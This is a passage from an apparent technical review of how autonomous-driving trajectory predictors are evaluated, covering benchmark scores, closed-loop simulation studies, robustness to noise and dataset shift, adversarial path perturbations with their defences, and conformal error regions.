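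The ranking also depended on the input. Schumann and colleagues tested histories of 1.5 and 4.5 s, each with two, four or ten positions per second. A network called ADAPT had the lowest minADE in three of the six combinations, Wayformer in two and FJMP in one. More detailed input often made the results worse, which Schumann and colleagues attribute to networks fitting tiny differences in the training data.

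Gadzhiev and Morochko instead found that accuracy fell steadily with fewer positions. Their network had no map and made one prediction instead of six, which may explain the difference. Schumann and colleagues also had only one result per combination, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

Training a large network repeatedly takes a lot of computing. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), a study of how surrounding road users affect predictions, trained each version of its single-vehicle predictors with five random seeds and reported the spread in results. It used only a fifth of Waymo's data for these tests to reduce the computing required.

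### The leading networks in 2026

Networks that use maps and neighbors are much more accurate than the small LSTM. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compares individual networks on the Argoverse 2 test split, including the MoCAR network, which builds each trajectory from learned 1.5-second pieces. *IMR* (Wang, Pan and Liu, 2026) lists the strongest benchmark entries. Its own entry is an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table also includes the two predictors that use neither maps nor neighbors.

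| Predictor | ADE, one prediction | FDE, one prediction | Miss rate, one prediction | minADE, best of six | minFDE, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.40 m | 11.62 m | 85% | – | – |
| Small LSTM | 3.11 m | 8.25 m | 81% | – | – |
| MoCAR | 1.61 m | 4.08 m | – | 0.62 m | 1.17 m |
| DeMo | 1.49 m | 3.74 m | – | 0.61 m | 1.17 m |
| IMR (ensemble) | 1.42 m | 3.54 m | 51% | 0.57 m | 1.08 m |
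| SEPT++ | 1.41 m | 3.51 m | 51% | 0.57 m | 1.09 m |

Even for the two most accurate entries, the most probable trajectory ended more than 2 m from the true position in about half of all cases.

Waymo's benchmark has no equivalent single-prediction scores. According to Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page, its distance errors use only the predicted trajectory closest to the true one, and the ranking depends on *soft mAP*, a version of mean average precision that doesn't penalize extra trajectories near the true one.

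In the 2024 results that Zhou and colleagues list, their single network had a soft mAP of 0.449 and a best-of-six final error of 1.08 m. An ensemble of their networks raised the soft mAP to 0.474 but also increased the final error to 1.18 m. MTR v3, an ensemble that also used lidar data, had the highest soft mAP in their list, at 0.497. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, July 2026) reported the best results so far on all of the benchmark's measures, with a network called DONUT-NLL.

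Knoche and colleagues explain why one score can improve while another gets worse. Placing several trajectories close together around the most likely future reduces minFDE, because one is likely to be very close to the true position. Soft mAP gives no credit for duplicates, so spreading the trajectories out raises it. Some teams train a separate network for each measure. DONUT-NLL is instead trained to predict a full probability distribution, and a separate step then selects the six trajectories that suit each measure. A small lead on a benchmark may therefore reflect tuning to its score.

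### How much maps and neighbors add

The single-prediction scores on Argoverse 2 all come from the same test split, so they allow a rough estimate of how much maps and neighbors contribute. Replacing the CV model with the small LSTM lowered the average error by 1.29 m. Replacing the LSTM with SEPT++ lowered it by another 1.70 m, or 57% of the total reduction. This second change also accounted for 58% of the reduction in final error and about 87% of the reduction in miss rate.

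These shares probably overstate the contribution of maps and neighbors, because the leading networks are also more elaborate than a single-layer LSTM trained on 50,000 scenes, and a better network might get more out of the vehicle's own history. A smaller bias makes the shares too low, because Gadzhiev and Morochko trained their LSTM to minimize the error of one trajectory, while the leading networks are trained to predict six.

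Retraining a single network with and without the extra inputs gives a cleaner estimate of what those inputs contribute. Removing the map reduced MultiPath's improvement over a straight-line prediction by only an eighth, but the network still received the paths of neighboring vehicles, which indicate a good deal about where the lanes are. On the NGSIM freeways, data on neighboring vehicles accounted for most of the gain.

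### Six guesses against one

With one prediction each, SEPT++ has a final error of 3.51 m, 70% lower than the CV model's 11.62 m. Its error falls to 1.09 m when the benchmark scores the best of six trajectories instead of the most probable one. Comparing that 1.09 m with the CV model's single prediction would overstate the reduction as 91%.

A constant-velocity model also improves when it is allowed more guesses. On NGSIM, making six guesses, each at a different speed, cut its final error by more than half. A fair best-of-six comparison would therefore include a constant-velocity model with six guesses, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues list one for Argoverse 2.

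Single-prediction scores are also biased, and Mercat and colleagues describe them as overly pessimistic. If 60% of drivers go straight at a junction and 40% turn, a predictor that knows these probabilities exactly and picks the more likely branch will still be wrong 40% of the time. Mercat and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of score as upper and lower bounds on the error.

### Easy and difficult scenes

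An average error also depends on how many of the scenes are easy. Suppose a CV model and a network both have an error of 0.5 m in easy scenes, but in difficult scenes the CV model's error is 8 m and the network's is 5 m.

| Share of difficult scenes | Constant velocity | Network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.25 m | 2.75 m | 35% |
| 5% | 0.88 m | 0.73 m | 17% |

The predictors are the same in both rows, but the average gain falls from 1.5 m to 0.15 m. Argoverse 2 is weighted toward unusual scenes, so the small LSTM's 29% advantage may not apply to an ordinary drive, as Gadzhiev and Morochko acknowledge.

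Easy scenes can also hide differences between networks. Xu and colleagues divided the Argoverse 2 validation scenes by how far the road user's heading changed. The table gives the final error for the best of six predicted trajectories.

| Network | All scenes | Heading changes by under 45° | Heading changes by 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet (2023) | 1.25 m | 1.10 m | 2.37 m |
| DONUT (2025) | 1.18 m | 1.07 m | 2.01 m |
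| MoCAR (2026) | 1.17 m | 1.07 m | 1.99 m |

MoCAR's average error was 6% lower than QCNet's overall, 16% lower in the 3,007 scenes with large turns and 3% lower in the others. Large turns remain much harder for all three networks. All six of MoCAR's predicted trajectories missed by more than 2 m in 28% of the scenes with large turns, compared with 12% of the others.

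## Testing a predictor inside a driving system

Open-loop tests leave out what happens when a predictor runs in a car. The planner acts on each prediction, other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, and the software repeats this cycle several times a second.

Suppose the ego vehicle could merge ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the software predicts that the car will hold its speed, the planner waits and the car drives past as predicted. If it predicts that the driver will brake at 2 m/s² to make room, the planner merges and the driver probably does brake, making that prediction correct too. After three seconds, the car's positions in the two cases differ by 9 m, so an open-loop test would count one of these correct predictions as a 9 m error.

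A prediction error matters only if it changes the ego vehicle's plan. If the predictor places a car in the next lane 2 m closer than it really is, the car may appear to be in the ego vehicle's path, causing needless braking. An error of 2 m in the other direction usually doesn't change the plan, but it raises the average displacement error (ADE) by the same amount.

Benchmarks usually score one prediction per scene, so they can't reveal whether a predictor keeps switching between "turns left" and "goes straight". Their distance scores also don't account for computing time. If a prediction takes a quarter of a second, a car at 15 m/s has moved nearly 4 m before the planner can use it.

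### Eight predictors in simulated crowds

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues ran the first large test of how much these effects matter. They chose ten predictors and ran eight of them in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded streets with real-world maps. The other two, the networks HOME and DSP, were too slow. The eight ranged from constant-velocity (CV) and constant-acceleration (CA) models to LaneGCN and HiVT, two networks that use maps and neighbors.

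Each predictor ran with two planners, RVO and DESPOT, which controlled only the ego vehicle's speed along a fixed path. RVO treats the predictions as certain and plans only a short time ahead. DESPOT simulates many possible futures, including other road users' responses, before choosing a speed. The driving score combined safety (how rarely the ego vehicle came within 1 m of another road user), average speed and smoothness.

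Tran and colleagues trained the learned predictors on scenes from the same simulator, so a change from real to simulated traffic can't explain the results. They published changes in the correlation between prediction error and driving score. I calculated the correlations below from those changes, taking the ideal to be −1, where lower error always goes with better driving.

| Error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
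|---|---|---|
| ADE on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE during the simulated drives | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With the DESPOT planner, the vehicle tended to drive better when its predictor had larger errors on recordings, although eight predictors are too few to rule out chance. With both planners, larger errors measured during the drives went with worse driving, as expected. But even with no real relationship, eight predictors would produce a correlation as strong as −0.51 about one time in five.

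Tran and colleagues attribute 70 to 77% of the mismatch between a predictor's accuracy on recorded data and its driving performance to what they call the *dynamics gap*, which arises because each predictor changes how the ego vehicle drives, and so how others respond. That share may be an overestimate because the in-simulation error and the driving score come from the same drives, so difficult traffic can raise the error and lower the score at the same time.

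They also varied the computing time. SUMMIT can slow its clock, giving the software 10 or 30 times as long as it would have on the road. The table gives driving scores, where higher is better.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
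| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| LSTM with neighbors | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest recorded trajectories | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Same, with neighbors | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the system drove best by a wide margin when it used either of the two physics-based models. The planner, DESPOT, needs many predictions to compare possible futures, and it has only about 33 ms per step. In that time it can run about 30 constant-velocity predictions but only one from HiVT, a learned predictor.

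With 30 times as much time, the gap nearly closed, and the plain LSTM slightly outperformed constant velocity, but the networks with maps still did not. Differences of one or two hundredths may be due to chance, since each experiment tested each predictor in only 50 scenarios.

The simulator probably helped the simple models. It supplied exact positions, without the measurement noise that makes the CA model so inaccurate on Argoverse 2. Simulated road users may also move more predictably than real ones.

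### Full-size and reduced networks with two planners

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested three newer transformer predictors (MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot) on real traffic scenes. They also made a smaller version of each, with 86%, 74% and 50% fewer parameters. For comparison, they added an *oracle*, which gives the planner the other vehicles' actual future paths, and kinematic predictors. One of these used constant velocity, and another produced six futures by varying the yaw rate or acceleration.

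One planner considers only the most probable trajectory of each road user. The other is a *contingency planner*, which prepares a separate plan for each of several predicted futures but keeps the first moments of all the plans identical. It can therefore delay a decision until the other driver's intention becomes clearer.

The researchers selected 50 interactive scenes of 15 seconds each from nuPlan, including merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings. At some point in each scene, the ego vehicle and another road user would have reached the same spot within three seconds of each other. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

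| Predictor | minADE in simulation | Collisions, single-trajectory planner | Score | Collisions, contingency planner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR, reduced | 0.98 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, reduced | 0.88 m | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
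| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| AutoBot, reduced | 1.18 m | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Kinematic | 2.93 m (one future), 1.52 m (six) | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. Even the kinematic predictor scored slightly higher with the contingency planner than the oracle did with the single-trajectory planner. The networks outscored the kinematic predictor only with the contingency planner, which can use several predicted futures. With the single-trajectory planner, the kinematic predictor tied for second behind the oracle, although it had the most collisions.

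In four of the six pairings, the smaller version of the network scored at least as well as the full one, and in the other two it was at most 0.005 behind. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that the larger networks are overfitted to recorded benchmarks.

Fifty scenes are too few to tell from the collision rates which network is safer, because a single scene accounts for 2%. The reduced MTR's one collision is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 11%, and the full version's four collisions with a rate from about 2% to 19%. The reduced MTR's apparent fourfold advantage may therefore be luck.

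The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and did not react to the ego vehicle. This made the runs comparable but left out the effect that Tran and colleagues considered most important. Replay may also put networks at a disadvantage. If a network predicts that a driver will make room for the ego vehicle, a real driver might do so, but a replayed car will only if it did in the recording.

### Predictions that flip between futures

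Bouzidi and colleagues measured *temporal consistency* as the distance between a car's positions in two successive predictions for the same future moment, divided by the car's speed. Lower values mean steadier predictions. The kinematic predictors scored about 1.1, the full and reduced versions of MTR and Wayformer scored 2.6 to 3.2, and the two AutoBots models scored 5.5 and 6.1.

The AutoBots also drove worst with the single-trajectory planner. If a network gives a left turn a 51% probability and straight driving 49%, a tiny change in the input can reverse the order. A planner that follows only the most probable future then has to replan, which can make the car jerk between braking and accelerating. The contingency planner is less sensitive because it prepares for both. But the AutoBots were also the least accurate networks, so the comparison can't show how much of their poor driving came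 from these reversals.

Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the consistency of predictions from moment to moment and driving performance with either of their planners, RVO and DESPOT. The choice of planners may explain the difference, because RVO uses only short-term predictions, which change less between moments, and DESPOT averages over many sampled futures.

A distance-based measure also rewards a predictor that never corrects itself. A constant-velocity model is very consistent even when it repeatedly predicts that a turning car will go straight. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a measure that allows for corrections. Predictions count as consistent if the most likely way for two road users to pass each other changes at most once, so they can switch from "passes behind" to "passes in front" but not back again.

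### How simulated drivers respond

A test with reactive simulated traffic can still be unrealistic. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe how nuPlan's simulator can control vehicles with the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM). These vehicles follow the center of their lane and adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because the researchers considered their behavior too hard to model.

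*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based traffic of this kind favors constant-velocity prediction. The paper compares the accuracy of constant velocity and LAformer, a learned predictor, over 0.1 s, the interval at which nuPlan's planners replan. Constant velocity was more accurate in every setting, but its relative advantage shrank when a learned model controlled the traffic. This horizon is far too short to judge a predictor for planning, but the change shows that a simulator's driver model can favor one kind of predictor.

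The same researchers built a planner, BIBeR, that accounts for the ego vehicle's influence on other vehicles. It starts with several candidate trajectories for every vehicle and repeatedly adjusts their probabilities, favoring those that suit each vehicle best given what the others are likely to do. The researchers compared BIBeR with a planner that chooses from the same ego trajectories but assumes that the other vehicles hold their velocity. Scores are out of 100, and a learned model controls the other vehicles.

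| Scenes | Constant velocity, no interaction | BIBeR with LAformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard validation scenes | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Randomly selected scenes | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Hard scenes | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Lane changes in traffic | 63.4 | 70.0 |

Constant-velocity prediction was good enough for routine driving, where the ego vehicle rarely needs another driver to make room. It did worse in lane changes, although there were only 30 of those scenes. BIBeR changes both the predictor and the reasoning about interaction, so its gain doesn't isolate the effect of learned prediction. The choice of driver model for the simulated traffic affected the score more than the choice of planner. In the same lane-change scenes, the constant-velocity planner scored 84.1 with IDM traffic, 21 points higher than with learned traffic.

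Better joint prediction of several vehicles doesn't necessarily help such a planner either. Distelzweig and colleagues replaced LAformer, which predicts each vehicle separately, with a joint predictor, and the score on the standard scenes fell from 89.8 to 81.9 with IDM traffic. They argue that the joint predictor had already fixed one outcome, such as the other car going first, so the planner could not choose another. The two predictors also differ in design, so a difference in accuracy may account for part of the drop.

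Another approach is *ego-conditioned* prediction, in which the predictor receives a candidate plan for the ego vehicle and predicts how others would respond to it. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* recommends it because existing benchmarks typically ignore the ego vehicle's plan. The risk is that the ego vehicle pulls out because the software wrongly predicts that others will yield. BIBeR limits this risk by checking whether its adjusted prediction matches each driver's observed motion better than LAformer's original prediction does. If it doesn't, BIBeR relies less on its adjustments.

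### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Running a simulated drive takes much longer than comparing predictions with recordings. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) therefore proposed a score that uses recordings but gives more weight to errors that affect the plan.

The method first learns a *cost function* from human driving that penalizes leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users. It then calculates how much the cost would change if a predicted position moved slightly. If the change is large, the plan is sensitive to that prediction, so the method gives more weight to errors in it.

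In one simulated head-on encounter, two predictions had identical average and final displacement errors. The one that veered into the ego vehicle's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, while the one that veered away had a sensitivity of 0.21. Distance alone would be a poor substitute for sensitivity, because the road users closest to the car are often pedestrians on the sidewalk who don't affect its plan.

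Ivanovic and Pavone avoided using any particular planner so that the score wouldn't favor predictors suited to it. The results of Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this choice has a drawback. AutoBot's unstable predictions did more harm with one planner than with the other, and a score that doesn't depend on the planner can't reflect that difference.

In *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), the weighting depends on the scene instead. A small network estimates the probability p that a scene is critical, and the score is

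p × spread + (1 − p) × (−ADE)

The spread measures the area covered by the predicted trajectories. The reasoning is that a planner needs to know about many possible futures at a busy intersection but mainly needs accuracy on a quiet highway. Da and colleagues tested the score with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenes. The table gives the score's correlation with driving performance, which should be clearly positive if the score is useful.

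| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (−ADE) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Spread | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Each correlation for accuracy compares different scenes with the same predictor. Fast, free-flowing traffic probably produces both larger errors in meters and more efficient driving, so the negative correlations do not mean that worse predictions cause better driving. The test shows which scenes go well, but it is little help in choosing a predictor.

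The combined score consistently correlates positively with driving performance, but it accounts for only 3 to 7% of the variation. For MTR and Wayformer, both components of the score correlate negatively with performance, so the positive correlation must come from how the scene classifier weights them. The score can also rise when a predictor scatters trajectories where no car would go. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to distances a vehicle could physically cover.

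### Results for whole planners

Several recent studies compare errors with closed-loop driving performance, but they test the planner or the whole driving system, not a predictor of other vehicles' motion. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for complete driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded ego paths correlated only weakly with the closed-loop score (rank correlation −0.36, not statistically significant). A score based on collisions, road boundaries, comfort and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The distances measure error in the ego vehicle's path, so they can't show whether more accurate predictions of other vehicles improve driving.

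In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) also predict a path for the ego vehicle, which then follows it in simulation. At a busy intersection in Frankfurt, the vehicle using a network trained only on recordings collided in 1.4% of six-second drives when the network planned once and in 14.0% when it replanned every half second. Each small deviation put the vehicle in a situation that the training data didn't cover. Training that included the network's own simulated mistakes reduced the collision rate with replanning to 5.8%. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths in this test too.

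The evidence is mixed on whether perfect predictions would improve a complete driving system. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) found that they didn't improve planning in systems that integrate prediction and planning, because those systems often failed to use the information. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that correcting a driving network's wrong internal predictions of nearby vehicles often led to safer plans. For networks of one design, Waymo's scaling study also suggests that better predictions help.

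### What a tester should measure

A test of a predictor should keep the planner, scenes and traffic the same and change only the predictor. It should include a constant-velocity model and an oracle, because the gap between their results shows how much prediction can matter with that planner. Bouzidi and colleagues found a gap between the kinematic predictor and the oracle of 0.049 with the single-trajectory planner and 0.133 with the contingency planner. The reduced MTR closed about three quarters of the larger gap. Testing with at least two planners reduces the risk of choosing a predictor that works well with only one.

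Collisions, progress and comfort should be reported separately. With the single-trajectory planner, MTR and the kinematic predictor had the same overall score, but the ego vehicle collided in 12% of scenes with MTR and 18% with the kinematic predictor. Progress matters because a predictor that always predicts other cars will cut in could avoid collisions by making the ego vehicle drive very slowly.

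The software should run at the same speed as it would on the car's own computer, and the tester should record how often the most probable future flips back and forth. Replayed traffic is useful for repeatable comparisons, but testing merges and unprotected turns also requires traffic that reacts to the car, preferably simulated with more than one driver model.

A test needs more scenes to detect a smaller difference between predictors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between collision rates of 8% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 550 independent scenes per predictor, 11 times as many as Bouzidi and colleagues used. Running both predictors on the same scenes can reduce that number if they tend to fail in the same ones.

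## Checking a predictor against noisy, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A constant-velocity (CV) model has no training data, so its equation determines how it fails. A given error in the estimated speed shifts the predicted position by the same amount in any city and on any type of road. A network's errors follow no such rule, because training fits its weights to particular traffic, sensors and data formats. Its output can be far off when the input differs from what it trained on, as happened when Gadzhiev and Morochko gave their LSTM sparser positions than those in its training data.

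Ordinary benchmarks rarely show how a predictor handles noisy, unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, because their test scenes come from the same cities, sensors and labeling software as their training scenes. Researchers therefore alter the inputs and measure how much the predictions change.

### Tracking noise

In *Mind the Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) added noise to Argoverse 2 and tested DeMo++, a transformer ranked among the benchmark's ten best entries. For road users the ego vehicle could see, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1% of their distance, or 5 cm at 50 m. The ego vehicle would know about the others only from radio messages, whose positions depend on the sender's satellite receiver. Those positions received noise of 0.1 to 2 m.

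| Noise in radioed positions | Final error, most probable trajectory | Final error, best of six | Miss rate, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, no noise | 3.70 m | 1.12 m | 12% |
| 0.1 m | 4.48 m | 1.48 m | 18% |
| 0.5 m | 5.44 m | 1.86 m | 23% |
| 1.0 m | 6.73 m | 2.43 m | 28% |
| 2.0 m | 8.78 m | 3.29 m | 32% |

The lowest noise level already raised the best-of-six error by a third. Part of that increase may come from heading errors, because the noise model uses the same number for position in meters and heading in radians. A visible car 100 m away therefore has a heading error of 0.1 radians, or about 6°, redrawn ten times a second. A real tracker smooths out much of this jitter. Satellite positioning errors also tend to drift slowly, which shifts a whole path instead of adding jitter to it. The test therefore probably overstates how much noise would increase the prediction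 error on a real car. Salehi and colleagues recommend more realistic training data but did not test whether it helps.

They did not test a physics-based model either, but its sensitivity to noise is easy to calculate in advance. With 0.1 m of noise and ten positions per second, a constant-velocity model that calculates speed from the last two positions has a speed error of about 1.4 m/s, which adds 8.5 m of position error after six seconds. Fitting a line to the last second of positions reduces the added position error to about 0.6 m.

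Even with 2 m of noise, DeMo++'s most probable trajectory had a lower final error than the 11.62 m that Gadzhiev and Morochko measured for a constant-velocity model on clean Argoverse 2 data.

### New cities and datasets

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted three datasets to a common format, trained networks on each one and tested them on all three. The table gives the results for MTR, the transformer with 64 intention points. The score is the final position error, in meters, of the best of six predicted trajectories, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the network gave that trajectory a low probability.

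| Trained on | Training trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The networks trained on Waymo data transferred best, and the amount of data was only part of the reason. When Feng and colleagues trained a separate AutoBot model on 30,000 trajectories from each of the three datasets, the Waymo version still had the lowest average error across them. The share of turns in Waymo's data is about twice that in the other two datasets.

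Some differences in labeling may have survived the conversion, so they also compared cities within nuPlan. AutoBot trained in Pittsburgh scored 2.4 there and 3.5 in Singapore. When trained in Singapore, it scored 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh. People drive on the left in Singapore, which may account for part of the gap. But AutoBot trained in Boston did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4), so other differences between cities matter too.

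A CV model's errors barely change between cities. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that 90% of the model's six-second errors on nuScenes were below 23.9 m in one city and below 23.7 m in the other. These errors are large, but an engineer who has measured them in Boston can roughly predict them in Singapore.

A newer test, *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025), used only Waymo's dataset. It sorted the recordings by the predicted road user's own situation, such as its speed and lane, and by its interactions with others, then left some cases out of MTR's training data. MTR's error rose by 5.0% when the situation and the interactions were each familiar but their combination was new, and by 14.7% when at least one of them was new. Changes to the network reduced these increases to 2.8% and 11.5%.

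Switching datasets did far more harm. On Waymo's scenes, an MTR model trained on Argoverse 2 scored 120% worse than one trained on Waymo data. The two studies use different measures, but the contrast suggests that differences in roads, labeling and scene selection cause much of the performance gap between datasets.

### Rare and dangerous scenes

Most predictors learn by minimizing the average error over all training scenes, so common scenes dominate. Suppose ten of 1,000 scenes are dangerous. Reducing the error by 5 cm in each of the other 990 lowers the average by about 5 cm, while reducing it by 4 m in each of the ten dangerous scenes lowers the average by 4 cm. Training therefore favors the small improvement in ordinary driving.

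Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, cite a Waymo study in which 11 rare kinds of scene, such as evading an out-of-control motorcycle, made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million miles of driving. They argue that training a predictor to minimize average error makes its predictions too smooth, which can hide an approaching collision. They give this as their reason for building a separate risk model but do not measure the effect.

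Training on more varied data helps with some rare cases. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone, its nuScenes score for U-turns to the right improved from 8.13 to 2.98. They also grouped scenes by how far a simple Kalman filter's predicted endpoint was from the true one. MTR's score improved from 4.52 to 2.97 where the filter was 30 to 50 m off, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 where it was 50 to 100 m off.

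Another approach is to emphasize unusual scenes during training. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this, identifying such scenes by prediction error, collision risk and complexity of motion. On the hardest 1% of cases, its error was up to 28.8% lower than that of the leading alternatives. That was the best result across tests on nuScenes and pedestrian recordings, so the typical gain for vehicles may be smaller.

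Rao and colleagues use three criteria because a scene's rarity does not determine how hard it is to predict or how dangerous it is. Even the hardest 1% of scenes in a research dataset include no fatal collisions, so a good score on those scenes is only indirect evidence about crashes.

### Deleting irrelevant road users

A network that takes neighboring vehicles into account may also react to ones that don't matter. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people per scene to mark every road user that could have influenced the driver of Waymo's recording vehicle. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, which was true of only 13% on average. They then deleted all the others and predicted the recording vehicle's path again.

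| Network | minADE, full scene | minADE, after deletion | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m |

The last column counts both increases and decreases in error. These changes amount to 26 to 38% of the original error for these networks, but the average error rose by only 3 to 6% because predictions improved in about 43% of scenes. The change was small in most scenes, but it exceeded 1 m in a few and sometimes reached 8 m. In one example, the network stopped predicting the right turn that the vehicle went on to make.

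Some sensitivity to the deletion is reasonable, because even vehicles that the driver ignores can provide information. A row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is, and cars moving off in the next lane suggest that the light is green. But Roelofs and colleagues also found that some predictions broke the rules of the road after the deletion, which suggests that the networks had relied on other vehicles instead of the map.

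Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the problem. In a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all road users, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m and the original error fell from 0.900 to 0.819 m. Wayformer was still a common comparison network in 2026, but the experiment does not cover newer designs such as DeMo++. A CV model would pass this test automatically because it ignores other road users.

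### Small deliberate changes to a path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a computer to search for small changes to a vehicle's observed path that would make the prediction as wrong as possible, instead of testing random changes. No position could move by more than 1 m, and speed and acceleration had to stay within the range of normal driving.

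Across three networks and three datasets, the average error rose by 167% and the final error by 150%. On one dataset, changes of at most 0.2 m still raised the average error by 86%. In one scene, a car driving alongside the ego vehicle seemed about to change lanes, so the planner braked at 12 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake.

Physics-based predictions can also be manipulated, but the same limits let an engineer calculate the largest possible error for a constant-velocity (CV) model. If the model receives two positions per second, moving the last two by 0.2 m in opposite directions changes the estimated speed by 0.8 m/s. After three seconds, the prediction is off by up to 2.6 m, including the 0.2 m shift in the starting position.

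Networks differ widely in their sensitivity. In the STEP benchmark, Schumann and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1 m and found that ADAPT's error rose by about 34%, while the errors of AutoBot and Wayformer rose more than sixfold. Three of the four networks they tested were less sensitive when trained on the large, varied Argoverse 2 dataset than when trained only on roundabouts.

Defenses usually sacrifice some accuracy in normal driving. Zhang and colleagues combined random changes to the training paths with smoothing, which lowered the error on manipulated paths by 26% but raised it on normal ones by 11%. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained directly on manipulated paths. They report that performance improved by 46% on such paths and fell by 3% on clean data.

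A newer defense, *randomized smoothing*, adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the predictions. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used 20 copies in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. The table gives average errors for changes of up to 1 m, using the most effective version of the defense with 0.25 m of noise.

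| Network and data | Normal | Manipulated | Normal, with smoothing | Manipulated, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, driving simulator | 1.17 m | 2.95 m | 1.16 m | 1.43 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 m | 0.75 m | 0.49 m | 0.57 m |
| Trajectron++, driving simulator | 0.47 m | 2.06 m | 0.47 m | 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 m | 6.34 m | 0.38 m | 1.10 m |

Smoothing had no drawback for ADAPT. For Trajectron++, it barely helped on the simulator data, and on the roundabout data it prevented most of the damage but tripled the error on normal inputs. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method for pedestrian predictors to certify how large a change the smoothed prediction can withstand.

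### Turning past errors into a region

A planner needs to know how far off a prediction may be. A 90% region is calibrated if it contains the vehicle's true position in 90% of cases. Conformal prediction, which Chugh and Dorn used to rescale their ellipses, can produce calibrated regions for any predictor, physics-based or learned. It uses the predictor's errors in calibration scenes kept out of training.

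Suppose a predictor's errors three seconds ahead in nine calibration scenes, from smallest to largest, are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.8, 4.1 and 7.5 m. If a tenth scene comes from the same kind of traffic, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that its error is no larger than the eighth on the list, which means the vehicle is within 4.1 m of its predicted position.

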